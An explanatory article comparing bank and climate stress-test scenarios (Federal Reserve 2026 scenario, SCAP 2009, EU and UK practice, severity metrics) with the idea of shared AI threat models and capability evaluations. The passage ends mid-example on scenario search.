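# Common stress scenarios in banking and climate as models for shared AI harm scenarios

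## Common reference scenarios and the bodies that issue them

A common reference scenario is a single published description of a hypothetical future that many institutions, or their supervisor, use to test how they would fare. Bank supervisors in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom write scenarios of deep recessions and check whether large banks would still have enough capital to keep lending. Climate researchers and a network of central banks publish sets of possible futures for emissions, warming and the economy, which thousands of institutions use for planning.

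AI developers have no close equivalent to the common scenarios used in bank stress tests. Each company mostly writes its own account of the harm its systems might do, then tests against that account. Kathryn Judge has reviewed the history of bank stress tests with AI testing in mind in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, an essay published by Microsoft. How much of that history applies to AI depends on who writes the scenario, who has to use it, and what happens to an institution that does badly.

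### Scenario, test and forecast

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes a severely adverse scenario, which describes a hypothetical deep recession. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) sets out quarterly paths for 28 economic variables, none of which refers to a particular bank. US unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent at the end of 2025 to 10 percent in the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30 percent and share prices by about 58 percent.

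The result is what happens to a given bank on those paths. First Citizens would set aside $14.5 billion for bad loans and lose $8.2 billion before tax over nine quarters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026). Its CET1 ratio, a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, would fall from 11.2 to 6.7 percent. Charles Schwab, a broker whose loans are mostly very safe, would earn $15.9 billion before tax in the same recession, and its ratio would never drop below its starting level. The $8.2 billion loss is a result, so it would change if First Citizens held other loans or the Federal Reserve used another model, while the scenario, including its 10 percent unemployment, would stay the same.

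A stress test is the whole procedure that leads from a scenario to results. In the American version, the Federal Reserve feeds its scenario and each bank's data into its own models, as it explains in the background to its *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026).

The Federal Reserve repeatedly says that its stress scenario is not a forecast, though people often take it for one. It also publishes a baseline scenario, close to the average of private forecasts, in which unemployment never exceeds 4.6 percent. If unemployment turned out five percentage points lower than projected, a forecast would have failed, but a stress test would not, because its purpose is to find out whether banks could withstand a severe recession.

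A scenario also differs from a sensitivity test, which changes one quantity and holds the rest constant, for example by calculating what a bond portfolio would be worth if interest rates rose by two percentage points. Sensitivity tests are quick and useful, but crises rarely change only one thing. In the 2026 scenario, share prices, property prices and interest rates all fall while unemployment rises, and the Federal Reserve uses a small model of the US economy to keep output, incomes and inflation consistent with the unemployment path. The combination affects the result because falling interest rates, for instance, raise the value of bonds a bank already owns, which offsets some of its losses on loans.

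A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by which steps, and with what result. Most of it concerns how the harm happens, whereas the bank scenario contains very little about how its recession happens. The recession in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario begins with an abrupt loss of appetite for risk. The Federal Reserve doesn't need to say whose appetite or why, because a bank's losses depend on the unemployment and prices that follow. Someone testing whether an AI system could help an attacker does need to specify the steps, because the tests cover those steps. A threat model could still serve as a common reference scenario if one body published it and many developers tested against it.

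### Who issues them, and what follows

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires an annual stress test. The Federal Reserve writes the scenario, and banks with at least $100 billion in assets must take part. The largest are tested every year and some others every second year, so the number of banks rose from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026. The results help set each bank's stress capital buffer, which is extra capital of at least 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets on top of a 4.5 percent minimum, according to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). All 32 banks stayed above the minimum after nearly $708 billion of losses in the 2026 scenario, but the results did not change their buffers because the Federal Reserve had voted in February to freeze them until 2027 while it considers public comments on its models.

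The EU splits the work between several bodies. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has the legal power to start and coordinate the tests (EBA, *EU-wide stress testing*). For the 2027 round, the European Systemic Risk Board and the European Central Bank (ECB) develop the adverse scenario, and the EBA's board settles the final version. The results of that round feed into the EBA's wider system of supervisory review, in which supervisors assess each bank. Banks mostly do the calculations themselves, under EBA rules. The EBA (2026) expects 63 banks from the EU and Norway to take part, covering about 75 percent of the EU banking sector.

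A scenario is common only within its jurisdiction, and two jurisdictions can choose quite different recessions. In the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025), geopolitical tension, broken trade links and supply shocks push inflation up, whereas inflation falls in the American scenario for 2026.

In the UK, the Bank of England sets stress tests for banks and building societies, insurers, and central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller in financial trades. It also runs exploratory scenarios across the whole financial system (Bank of England, *Stress testing*). It uses the results of the bank tests partly to set the countercyclical capital buffer, a requirement that regulators can raise across the system when risks build up (Feldberg and Metrick 2021, *Stress Tests and Policy*).

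Climate scenarios come with much weaker obligations. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, develops climate scenarios with academic modelling teams and publishes them. They cover physical risk, meaning losses from climate change itself, and transition risk, meaning losses from the policies and technologies that reduce emissions. Nobody has to use them just because the NGFS has published them. A central bank may use them in a climate exercise, or an insurer in its own planning, and the user or its supervisor then decides any consequences.

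Climate scientists use two more families of scenarios. Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe how societies might develop, and Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) describe how much warming influence greenhouse gases might exert. The research community builds these scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, assesses them. People often mistakenly call them "IPCC scenarios" because the IPCC uses them in its reports and because it commissioned its own emissions scenarios until 2000, later leaving that work to researchers. Scientists, governments and companies use the pathways as a shared input rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

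### The 2009 exercise and its backstop

Banks had run their own stress tests for years, usually on single lines of business. In February 2009, US supervisors for the first time applied the same scenarios to the 19 largest bank holding companies at once, in the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). Together, these companies held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve throughout, recalled in *Stress Testing Banks* (2013) that unemployment had risen from 5 to 9 percent in twelve months. The government had already put tens of billions of dollars into banks that passed a more traditional check of their current health, but Feldberg and Metrick note that investors were still nervous.

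SCAP had a baseline that followed private forecasts and one "more adverse" scenario, and supervisors used only the adverse one to decide how much capital a bank needed. Ross, Rhee and Metrick, in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises*, reproduce the figures:

| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | More adverse 2009 | More adverse 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output (%) | −2.0 | 2.1 | −3.3 | 0.5 |
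| Average unemployment (%) | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Change in house prices (%) | −14 | −4 | −22 | −7 |

The designers put the probability of the adverse path at roughly 15 percent for output and unemployment, and roughly 10 percent for house prices, according to the ECB (2010). Its average unemployment rate of 8.9 percent for the year doesn't look especially harsh, since unemployment was already around 9 percent that spring. The final loss estimate was harsher, at 9.1 percent of all loans over two years, worse than any two-year period for US commercial banks since 1920. Banks made the first estimates using ranges of loss rates from the supervisors as a guide, and supervisors then checked and adjusted them.

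The Federal Reserve published the results for each bank on May 7, in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The Fed estimated that the 19 banks could lose as much as $600 billion over 2009 and 2010. Ten of them fell short of the target for the end of 2010, which was common equity of 4 percent of risk-weighted assets and broader "Tier 1" capital of 6 percent. Their combined shortfall was $185 billion measured at the end of 2008, but asset sales, restructured capital and better earnings than the scenario assumed had cut it to $75 billion by the time of publication. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion and PNC $0.6 billion. Supervisors normally keep such findings confidential, but said they published these because they needed to restore confidence.

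Banks that fell short in the test had six months to find capital, and any that could not raise it privately could turn to the Treasury's Capital Assistance Program. The terms were deliberately unattractive. The Treasury would buy preferred shares that paid a 9 percent dividend, and the bank would have to accept limits on executive pay. No bank applied, and the programme closed that November. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that by then common equity at the ten banks had risen by more than $77 billion. Nine of them had met their targets without further government money. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed public capital and got it from a separate rescue programme for the car industry.

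The money mattered even though no one drew on it, because a supervisor that cannot cover a bank's capital shortfall has good reason not to find one. Announcing that a named bank is short of capital may start a run that causes it to fail. Judge argues that US regulators were willing to run a rigorous test because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise banks. John Dugan, who supervised the national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, said much the same in April 2010, about a year after the test. In remarks released by his agency, the OCC (2010), he said that publishing results for individual firms without that ready capital would have been "very risky and very possibly counterproductive". He also opposed routine publication in normal times.

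*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) turned this reasoning into a formal model. Some banks hold good assets and others hold bad ones, and each bank knows which it has but lenders do not. If lenders think bad banks are common enough, they stop lending to good banks too (the "lemons" problem, named after the market for used cars). The government can publish a signal about each bank and chooses how accurate the signals are. Accurate signals revive lending to good banks, but they also show depositors which banks are weak. Depositors then run on the weak banks, which have to sell their assets at a loss.

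A government with money can stop the run by guaranteeing deposits. In the model, raising Ψ in taxes costs the economy γΨ² in waste, so a low γ represents a strong fiscal position. Other things equal, the lower γ is, the more the government discloses. When runs are rare but costly, a government with a low γ can spend less on average than one that is afraid to disclose, because the latter has to subsidise credit instead.

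European experience fits the model. EU supervisors ran a test in 2009 without publishing the results, then published a 2010 test that was weak on banks' exposure to government debt. The ECB's 2014 review was much more rigorous, and by then the euro area had financial backstops. Together with the American capital injections before SCAP, these cases suggest that financial support and candid disclosure are each insufficient alone. These are only a few cases, though. In the spring of 2009 the Federal Reserve was also lending heavily and another agency was guaranteeing bank debt, so the effect of the backstop is hard to separate from that of everything else.

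Some of the restored confidence may have reflected investors' trust in Treasury support rather than what they learned about the banks from the test. Ross and colleagues cite a government report on the worry that SCAP had in effect marked banks with more than $100 billion in assets as too big to fail. In 2009, Moody's raised its ratings on deposits and senior debt at the six largest US banks because it expected the government to support them.

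### AI threat models and evaluations

Developers usually begin assessing whether a new AI model is dangerous with a threat model, which describes how the AI model could contribute to a particular harm. For example, a threat model might describe a person with little training who tries to make and release a pathogen. It would cover which steps that person could not manage alone, which of those steps the AI model could help with, and how many people might die. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether the AI model can do things that would help cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting the laboratory work needed to make the pathogen or breaking into a simulated company network. The evaluation relates to the threat model roughly as a bank stress test relates to the recession scenario it uses. A high score on laboratory questions is of little use until someone has specified which harm it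 is relevant to and how.

When each developer picks both the threat model and the test, outsiders can't easily tell whether one company's model is safer than another's or just took an easier test. A common set of harm scenarios would make results more comparable. Comparability was a large part of what Bernanke valued in the bank scenarios, because it let supervisors spot outliers and see what one shock would do to all the big banks together. Developers would also have less room to choose cases that their models handle well. If the set were published, the public could see which harms companies and governments are guarding against and object to what is missing. Developers could still write their own scenarios as well. Feldberg and Metrick point out that a bank will always know more than its supervisor about its own particular risks, and Bernanke described how the Federal Reserve had banks write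 their own scenarios alongside the common one.

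## How one bank scenario becomes a capital requirement for each bank

Comparing institutions requires both a common scenario and an estimate of what it would do to each of them. For large American banks, the Federal Reserve makes these estimates with one set of models, then converts the projected fall in each bank's capital ratio into a stress capital buffer.

### The recession in the 2026 scenario

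The Federal Reserve published its final 2026 severely adverse scenario in February 2026. In the scenario, appetite for risk falls first. Households then spend less, businesses cut jobs and investment, and lost income and wealth prolong the recession in the United States and abroad.

Of the 28 variables, 16 describe the US economy. The other 12 give growth, inflation and the exchange rate for the euro area, the UK, Japan and developing Asia. Each path runs for 13 quarters, from the start of 2026 to early 2029. These are the main American ones:

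| Variable | Change from the end of 2025 | Peak or low point |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% to 10% | Q3 2027 |
| Output (real GDP) | down 4.6% | Q2 2027 |
| House prices | down 30% | Q4 2027 |
| Commercial property prices | down 39% | Q4 2027 |
| Share prices | down 58% | Q3 2026 |
| Expected share price volatility (VIX index) | 26 to 72 | Q2 2026 |
| Extra yield on BBB corporate bonds over 10-year Treasuries | 1.0 to 5.7 points | Q3 2026 |
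| 3-month Treasury rate | 3.7% to 0.1% | Q2 2026 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 4.1% to 2.3% | Q4 2026 |
| Consumer price inflation | 2.8% to 1.0% | Q4 2026 |

Share prices reach their low within three quarters, while unemployment and property prices take nearly two years to reach their worst levels. The Federal Reserve chooses these paths, and those of most other market prices, using guides that limit how severe each one can be. A small economic model derives output, inflation and the 3-month interest rate from the unemployment path, using textbook relationships: output falls as unemployment rises (Okun's law), inflation falls when unemployment is high (the Phillips curve), and the central bank cuts rates when output and inflation are low (the Taylor rule). Abroad, output falls by 6 to 7 percent in the euro area, the UK and Japan.

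### Extra shocks for trading banks

Banks with large trading operations hold positions whose value changes daily with market prices, and a slow recession would not test those positions very well. The Federal Reserve therefore adds a global market shock, a sudden set of price moves that it applies to the positions these banks held on October 17, 2025. The whole loss counts in the first quarter and lowers the bank's capital in every later quarter. The Federal Reserve bases the size of the shock on a one-month horizon for markets where banks can sell quickly, such as government bonds, and on a three-month horizon for some securities that are harder to sell.

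The shock applies to banks whose trading assets and liabilities come to at least $50 billion or 10 percent of their total assets, except those in the lightest category of regulation. Eight banks faced it in 2026: Bank of America, Barclays US, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank's American arm (DB USA), Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. These eight banks also had to assume the default of their largest counterparty, the trading partner whose failure would cost them most after the market shock. BNY Mellon and State Street, which mainly hold securities on behalf of investors, had to assume only the default.

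The 2026 market shock resembles the oil crisis of the 1970s. Investors come to expect persistently high inflation, and commodity prices and Treasury yields rise sharply. In the recession scenario, however, Treasury yields fall in the same quarter. Yields can't rise and fall at once, so the two parts together are less plausible than either alone. But using both helps the test, because a bank can't do well in every part simply by holding bonds that gain when interest rates fall.

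### From losses to capital

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) first uses models to estimate a loss rate for each type of loan. *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (Glasserman and Li, 2022) writes the loss rate as a function f(x, z), where x is the features of a bank's loans and z is the scenario variables, such as unemployment. The Fed estimates f from the past losses of many banks, then applies it to each bank separately.

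The loss in dollars is the loss rate multiplied by the amount lent. In the June 2026 results, the Federal Reserve projected that the 32 banks would lose 17.1 percent of their credit card loans, or $203 billion, but only 1.5 percent of their ordinary US mortgages, or $22.5 billion. The projected loss rates for business loans and commercial property loans were both around 9 percent.

Other models project revenue and running costs. Across all 32 banks, interest and other income exceeded running costs by $719 billion over nine quarters. Provisions for bad loans took up $635 billion of that, trading and counterparty losses another $37 billion, and losses on securities and other items $46 billion. That left about $1 billion before tax.

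The banks therefore roughly broke even over the whole period, but their combined CET1 ratio dropped from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent over the first four quarters, then recovered to 12.7 percent by the end. The ratio dips because the losses arrive early and the revenue to cover them takes longer to build up. Risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the ratio, barely change, so banks don't improve their projected ratios by cutting lending.

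A bank with high loan losses can still lose little capital if it earns enough to cover them. Synchrony, which specialises in credit cards, had the highest loan loss rate of any bank, at 20.7 percent. But its revenue after costs was $25.5 billion against loan provisions of $16.7 billion, so its CET1 ratio fell only from 12.6 to 12.5 percent. First Citizens had a loss rate of 8.6 percent, but its ratio fell by 4.5 percentage points because it earned too little to cover its losses.

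### The stress capital buffer

The Federal Reserve then uses the lowest point of each bank's ratio to calculate its stress capital buffer:

**Stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)**

The dividends appear separately because the projection assumes the bank pays none on its ordinary shares. From the 2028 cycle, the Federal Reserve will base the buffer on the average of a bank's two latest tests, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

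A hypothetical bank's CET1 ratio starts at 12.0 percent and falls to 9.2 percent in the scenario. The bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets over four quarters. The 2.8-point fall plus the dividends comes to 3.3 percent. This is above the minimum buffer of 2.5 percent, so the bank's buffer is 3.3 percent. If the ratio had fallen by only 1.5 points, the sum would have been 2.0 percent, and the bank would have received the 2.5 percent minimum.

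The 3.3 percent buffer is added to the 4.5 percent minimum, so this bank needs 7.8 percent. The very largest banks face a further surcharge. If the bank entered the recession with exactly 7.8 percent, lost 2.8 points and paid out 0.5 points in dividends, it would still have 4.5 percent at its low point. A bank that actually falls below 7.8 percent can keep operating, but the rules restrict its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

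The buffer depends on how far a bank's capital ratio falls, whatever level it starts from. In the 2026 test, DB USA's ratio fell the most, from 22.6 to 14.4 percent, but its lowest point was still more than twice that of First Citizens, whose 6.7 percent was the lowest of any bank. Under the formula, DB USA would need a buffer of at least 8.2 percent, and First Citizens at least 4.5 percent. The ratio fell by less than 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks, so before counting dividends they would all have had the minimum buffer of 2.5 percent. A common scenario therefore distinguishes much better among the banks it hits hard than among the rest.

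### Who runs the models

Some large American banks must also run the scenario through their own models, but the buffer depends on the Federal Reserve's projection. In the EU exercise, banks do most of the calculations, but the EBA's rules limit what they can project. In recent rounds, banks have had to assume that their balance sheets keep the same size and mix throughout, so they cannot project selling their worst assets before the losses arrive. Supervisors compare each bank's figures with those of its peers and with their own models, then press the bank to revise anything that looks too optimistic. The EBA has also taken over some of the modelling. In 2023, for example, it replaced banks' own projections of fee income with a central model.

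The Bank of England combines the two approaches. Since 2025 it has run its main capital test of the largest UK lenders every second year. The lenders submit their own projections, and Bank staff examine and adjust them, partly using the Bank's own models. Between full tests the Bank can rely on its own models, as it did in a smaller exercise in 2024.

American results are the easiest to compare. The Federal Reserve uses the same models for every bank, so differences in projected losses come from the data about each bank. In Europe, some of the difference may come from the banks' own models, or from one bank being more optimistic and persuading its supervisor. But banks know things about their borrowers that a supervisor's data leave out, and using many models makes one mistake less likely to affect every bank. If AI developers each ran their own tests against a shared threat model, the arrangement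 would be closer to the European one, though without supervisors to challenge the results.

### One model for unlike banks

The Federal Reserve's stated principle is that "two firms with the same portfolio receive the same results for that portfolio". Banks have complained that this approach overlooks differences between them. In 2020 five banks asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider their buffers. Regions argued that the models ignored its protection against interest rate changes, and Citizens said they ignored its agreements to share losses on some consumer loans. The Federal Reserve rejected all five requests, citing its policy of building models for the industry as a whole.

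These banks wanted the Federal Reserve to add information to its models. Glasserman and Li ask a different question: if banks really do differ, how should a regulator combine them into one model? They suppose that the loss rate Y at bank s follows

Y_s = α_s + β_s X_s + ε_s

where X_s is a feature of the bank's loans, such as the share of them that are overdue, and β_s is how strongly losses respond to it. The constant α_s covers everything else that makes the bank's losses high or low, and ε_s is random error. The regulator has to replace all the α_s and β_s with one α and one β. An obvious way is to pool the data from every bank and fit a single line, ignoring which bank each observation came from.

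This treats banks equally but can still be unfair. Glasserman and Li imagine a bank with outdated computer systems that monitors its borrowers badly and also lends a lot to energy companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this bank has about 50 percent of its loans in energy and loses 3 percent in a downturn, while a better-run bank has about 10 percent in energy and loses 1 percent. At both banks, small changes in the energy share don't change losses, so energy lending isn't causing them. But a line fitted to the pooled data would add about half a percentage point of loss for every ten points of energy lending. If the better-run bank then raised its energy share to 50 percent, its projected loss would triple and it would need more capital, because the other bank's poor monitoring had raised the estimated effect of energy lending.

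The energy share affects the projection here only because it gives away which bank holds the loans. Glasserman and Li express this as

β_pool = β_F + Λδ

where β_F is the response of losses to the feature within banks. Λ measures how well the feature predicts a bank's identity, and δ measures how much losses differ between banks for reasons that the model is supposed to ignore. The extra term can be large enough to reverse the sign of β, so that a feature which raises losses appears to reduce them. Pooling can even mean that when one bank improves its risk management, projected losses rise at all the others.

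Their remedy is to give each bank its own constant while estimating the model, then discard those constants when projecting losses. In the energy example, the effect of energy lending would drop to zero and both banks would have a projected loss of 2 percent. That is too high for the well-run bank and too low for the badly run one, so fairness in this sense reduces accuracy. Glasserman and Li prove that any other single linear model with smaller average errors must get its advantage partly from using the loan data to infer the bank's identity. If the regulator won't allow that, it has to address bad computers through ordinary supervision.

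Glasserman and Li used public data on 35 large banks from 2001 to 2021 and found that pooling made a statistically significant difference for credit cards, mortgages and business loans, but not for commercial property. For mortgages, the difference at a typical bank equaled 27 percent of its average loss rate. The distortion can therefore be large, but these findings don't establish how large it is in the official test, because Glasserman and Li had much less detailed data than the Federal Reserve and could not test its confidential models.

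The Federal Reserve has since opened its models to public comment, in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). In September 2026 it also asked for comments on a model of non-interest income that would better reflect differences between banks' businesses (鲍, 2026, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, in Chinese).

### The 2026 results and the frozen buffers

The combined CET1 ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points in the 2026 test, compared with 1.8 points in 2025. The largest fall of the last seven years was 2.8 points, in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026).

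The 2026 scenario was harsher than the 2025 one in some ways and milder in others, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains in the introduction to its results. Commercial property prices fell by 39 percent, compared with 30 percent in the 2025 scenario, and share prices fell by 58 percent, compared with 50 percent. But output fell by only 4.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent, and the 10-year Treasury yield dropped by 1.8 points instead of 3.3.

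The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) show how much each part of the calculation contributed to the change from 2025. Higher loan provisions made the fall in the ratio 0.2 points larger than in 2025. Smaller gains on bonds added another 0.2 points, because interest rates fell less. Higher net interest income reduced the fall by 0.5 points, partly because rates stayed higher in the scenario and partly because banks had earned more in 2025, which the models carry forward. Other items reduced it by a further 0.1 points. The models were largely the same in both years, but the 2026 test covered more banks, so even this comparison is imperfect.

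None of this changed any bank's buffer, because the Federal Reserve had frozen buffers until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the delay would allow it to correct any deficiencies in the models that public comments revealed (Federal Reserve, 2026). *DFAST 2026* (2026), an analysis by Risk Quantum, found that 23 of the 30 banks with an earlier result had a smaller fall in capital than in their previous test. It also found that without the freeze, 16 banks would have had a lower buffer and First Citizens a higher one.

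## Choosing how severe a bank scenario should be

*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that all 32 banks passed the 2026 test and that their combined capital fell by less than in any test since the Federal Reserve reformed the system in 2020. In *Stress testing the stress tests*, Vigna (2026) wondered whether the tests were stressful enough. A few months earlier, a commenter had told the Federal Reserve that the 2026 scenario was too severe to be plausible. Both could be right, because an improbable scenario may still do banks little damage.

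### Severe and plausible

Supervisors usually want a scenario to be "severe but plausible". Severity is how bad the conditions are by some stated measure, such as comparison with past crises. Plausibility is how well the scenario fits what is known about how the variables move together.

Severity and plausibility often conflict, since harsher recessions are usually rarer. But a less plausible scenario isn't always more severe. A recession in which unemployment rose by five percentage points while house prices rose by 20 percent would be very strange, yet a mortgage lender would probably suffer less in it than in an ordinary one. A scenario designer who aimed only for extremes might choose one like this, which is implausible and also a weak test.

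Requiring scenarios to be strictly plausible can make them too mild, because people judge plausibility largely by what they have seen. In 2006, few American mortgage lenders were prepared for house prices to fall by a quarter nationwide. A supervisor who asked them to approve that scenario would probably have ended up with a milder one. Climate researchers have a similar argument about scenarios with very high emissions.

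A scenario's severity is also different from the damage it does to banks. In *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, published by the ECB, Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out that higher interest rates can hurt the economy while increasing what banks earn on loans. Something similar has happened in the American results, where the Levy Economics Institute attributes the smaller falls in capital since 2024 to higher projected revenue, helped by rising long-term interest rates, rather than to lower projected losses. The small fall in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the scenario's recession was mild.

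### Past crises and fixed rules

The simplest way to set severity is to copy a past crisis. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, foreign output, inflation and exchange rates depart from normal by about as much as they did in the 2007–2009 financial crisis, according to its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). The Bank of England published figures from that crisis next to its 2025 scenario, though Figueres and colleagues note that the Bank didn't discuss severity explicitly.

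A supervisor who copies a past recession has a good answer to anyone who says the scenario could never happen. But there are few deep recessions to copy, and the next one may start from different weaknesses. A copied scenario can also become outdated, as did the house price scenario that OFHEO, a former US housing regulator, used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Another way to choose severity is to write a rule for each variable. The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted its current scenario design framework on September 30, 2026, and the framework reportedly closely follows a 2025 proposal. The 2019 version, which governed the 2026 scenario, already had rules for unemployment and house prices. The 2025 proposal added more detailed rules for other variables, and the Federal Reserve referred to these when it set the 2026 values. The table gives the 2019 rules for unemployment and house prices and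 the proposed rules for the rest.

| Variable | Rule | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 3 to 5 points over 6 to 8 quarters, or up to 10%, whichever is higher | Up 5.5 points, to 10% |
| House prices relative to disposable income | Down at least 25%, and further if needed to reach the low point of the Great Recession | House prices down 30% |
| Share prices | Down 50%, plus or minus half of the past year's rise or fall, up to 10 points | Down 58% |
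| Commercial property prices | Down 30% to 45%, depending on the Federal Reserve's view of the market | Down 39% |
| Extra yield on BBB corporate bonds | Up 1 point, or to between 5 and 6 points, whichever is higher | Up 4.7 points, to 5.7 |
| Extra interest on mortgages over 10-year Treasuries | Up 0.7 to 1.6 points, to at least 3 points | Up 1.3 points, to 3.4 |

The unemployment rule produces quite different recessions depending on where the economy starts:

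| Starting unemployment | After a rise of 3 to 5 points | Peak under the rule | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 7.5% to 9.5% | 10% | 5.5 points |
| 8% | 11% to 13% | 11% to 13% | 3 to 5 points |

The 2026 scenario began with unemployment at 4.5 percent. Even a five-point rise from there would leave unemployment below 10 percent, so the 10 percent floor determines the peak. The floor always determines the peak when unemployment starts below 5 percent, and it has no effect when unemployment starts above 7 percent. Below 5 percent, each one-point drop in the starting rate adds one point to the scenario's rise, so an economy with 3.5 percent unemployment would face a rise of 6.5 points.

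The scenario is therefore more severe in good times, measured by how far conditions worsen. The peak is higher in the economy that starts at 8 percent, but banks there have probably already taken some of their losses, and under the rule they don't face a further rise of five or six points.

Supervisors want scenarios to be harsher in booms because a constant shock could make the financial cycle worse, an effect economists call procyclicality. In a boom, few borrowers default and banks look strong, so projected losses would shrink and capital requirements would fall just as banks were lending more freely. In a slump, the requirements would rise and banks might cut lending when the economy most needs it.

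The house price rule works much the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratio of house prices to income is 100 and that its low point in the Great Recession was 70. The ratio then has to fall by 30 percent. If a housing boom had raised it to 110, it would have to fall by 36 percent. From 85, a fall to 70 would be only 18 percent, so the 25 percent minimum would apply. In the 2026 scenario, new data slightly raised the starting ratio between the proposal in October 2025 and the final version in February, so the fall in house prices went from 29 to 30 percent.

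The share price rule depends even more directly on the market. It sets the fall at 50 percent plus half of the percentage change in share prices over the previous year. The 58 percent fall therefore implies that prices had risen by about 16 percent. If they had instead fallen by 20 percent, the scenario would have contained a further fall of only 40 percent.

The Bank of England has the same aim but relies more on judgement. Since 2016, it has designed its regular tests to be harsher when its Financial Policy Committee thinks that financial risks are building up, and milder once those risks have turned into losses. Committee members can look directly at credit growth and household debt, whereas the American unemployment rule responds only to unemployment, which can be low for years without a credit boom. But a committee has to be willing to call a boom dangerous while most people are enjoying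 it, and the American rules don't depend on anyone doing that.

### Measuring severity across Europe

Choosing the severity is harder in the EU, because the scenario has to be severe in many countries with different economic histories. The officials who design it measure severity by how far total output falls over three years. Figueres and colleagues propose a broader set of measures, some comparing the scenario with the past and others with a model's projections.

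Their simplest measure scores each variable on a straight-line scale, where 0 is the average of mild past downturns and 100 is the worst past episode. If output fell by 1 percent in a typical mild recession and 5 percent in the worst one (again invented numbers), a scenario with a 4 percent fall would score 75. They then average the scores across variables. One version gives more weight to the variables that reduced banks' capital the most in past tests.

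The scores come from 12 euro area countries that have had enough crises to provide a scale. They vary a lot with the region chosen. In a country that has never had a really bad recession, a smaller fall in output is enough to score 100, so the same fall scores higher there than in a country with a worse history.

Scoring each variable separately also doesn't test whether the variables make sense together. To check this, Figueres and colleagues use a statistical model of eight variables in each euro area country, including output, unemployment, interest rates and house prices. Random shocks in the model push the economy away from its expected path. The researchers calculate how far they would have to shift the distribution of those shocks to turn the baseline scenario into the adverse one, and express this on a scale from 0.5 to 1. A score of 0.5 means no shift, like a fair coin, and a score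 near 1 means a large shift, like a coin that almost always lands on the same side.

The 2020 scenario scored 0.81 and the 2021 scenario slightly more. The score rose to about 0.93 in 2023, then dropped to about 0.90 in 2025. In a system with eight variables and twelve quarters, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a single shock of ten standard deviations. The same total severity can also come from 96 shocks of about one standard deviation each, one for each variable in each quarter, which is much more plausible than a single shock of that size.

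They also calculate the score for each country to check that the scenario is similarly severe across countries. The scores varied widely in 2021. They were higher and closer together in 2023, then spread out somewhat in 2025 but stayed above 0.8, which Figueres and colleagues regard as a sensible lower limit for a severe but plausible scenario.

But they don't propose an upper limit. They use the same score to measure severity and implausibility, reasoning that stress scenarios always lie on the bad side of the distribution. Someone who wants a harder test could therefore welcome a rise from 0.90 to 0.93, while someone who wants a believable one could object to it. The score can't be used to settle that disagreement.

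Whether the 2023 or the 2025 scenario is more severe also depends on whether one adjusts for the state of the financial system at the start. On the unadjusted scores, 2023 is slightly harsher. But the 2023 scenario began in a period of high financial stress, when a deep recession was less surprising. Figueres and colleagues estimate the worst 5, 10 and 20 percent of outcomes for output, given the financial stress in each scenario. Relative to these estimates, the 2025 output path is more extreme than the 2023 path.

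A further adjustment uses a model in which the same shocks do more damage when debt and other systemic risks are high. In this model, the shocks behind the 2025 scenario would have caused a recession an estimated 0.9 percentage points deeper than in the official scenario if they had struck in the conditions of 2023, and 3.0 points deeper in those of 2021. By this measure, the 2025 scenario is the harshest of the three. The result also supports making scenarios harsher in booms, because a supervisor who asks for the same fall in output every time is in effect setting an easier test when risks are high.

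### Searching for the worst plausible case

All these methods start with a scenario, or a rule for making one, and then assess its severity. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), by Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, instead starts with a limit on how implausible a scenario may be, then searches all scenarios within that limit for the one that causes the largest loss.

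They measure implausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which shows how far a combination of values lies from the average after allowing for how the variables usually move together. For two variables it is

D² = (u² − 2ρuh + h²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here u is the rise in unemployment and h is the fall in house prices, both measured in standard deviations from what was expected, and ρ is their correlation. Suppose one standard deviation is 2 percentage points for unemployment and 10 percent for house prices, and ρ is 0.6.

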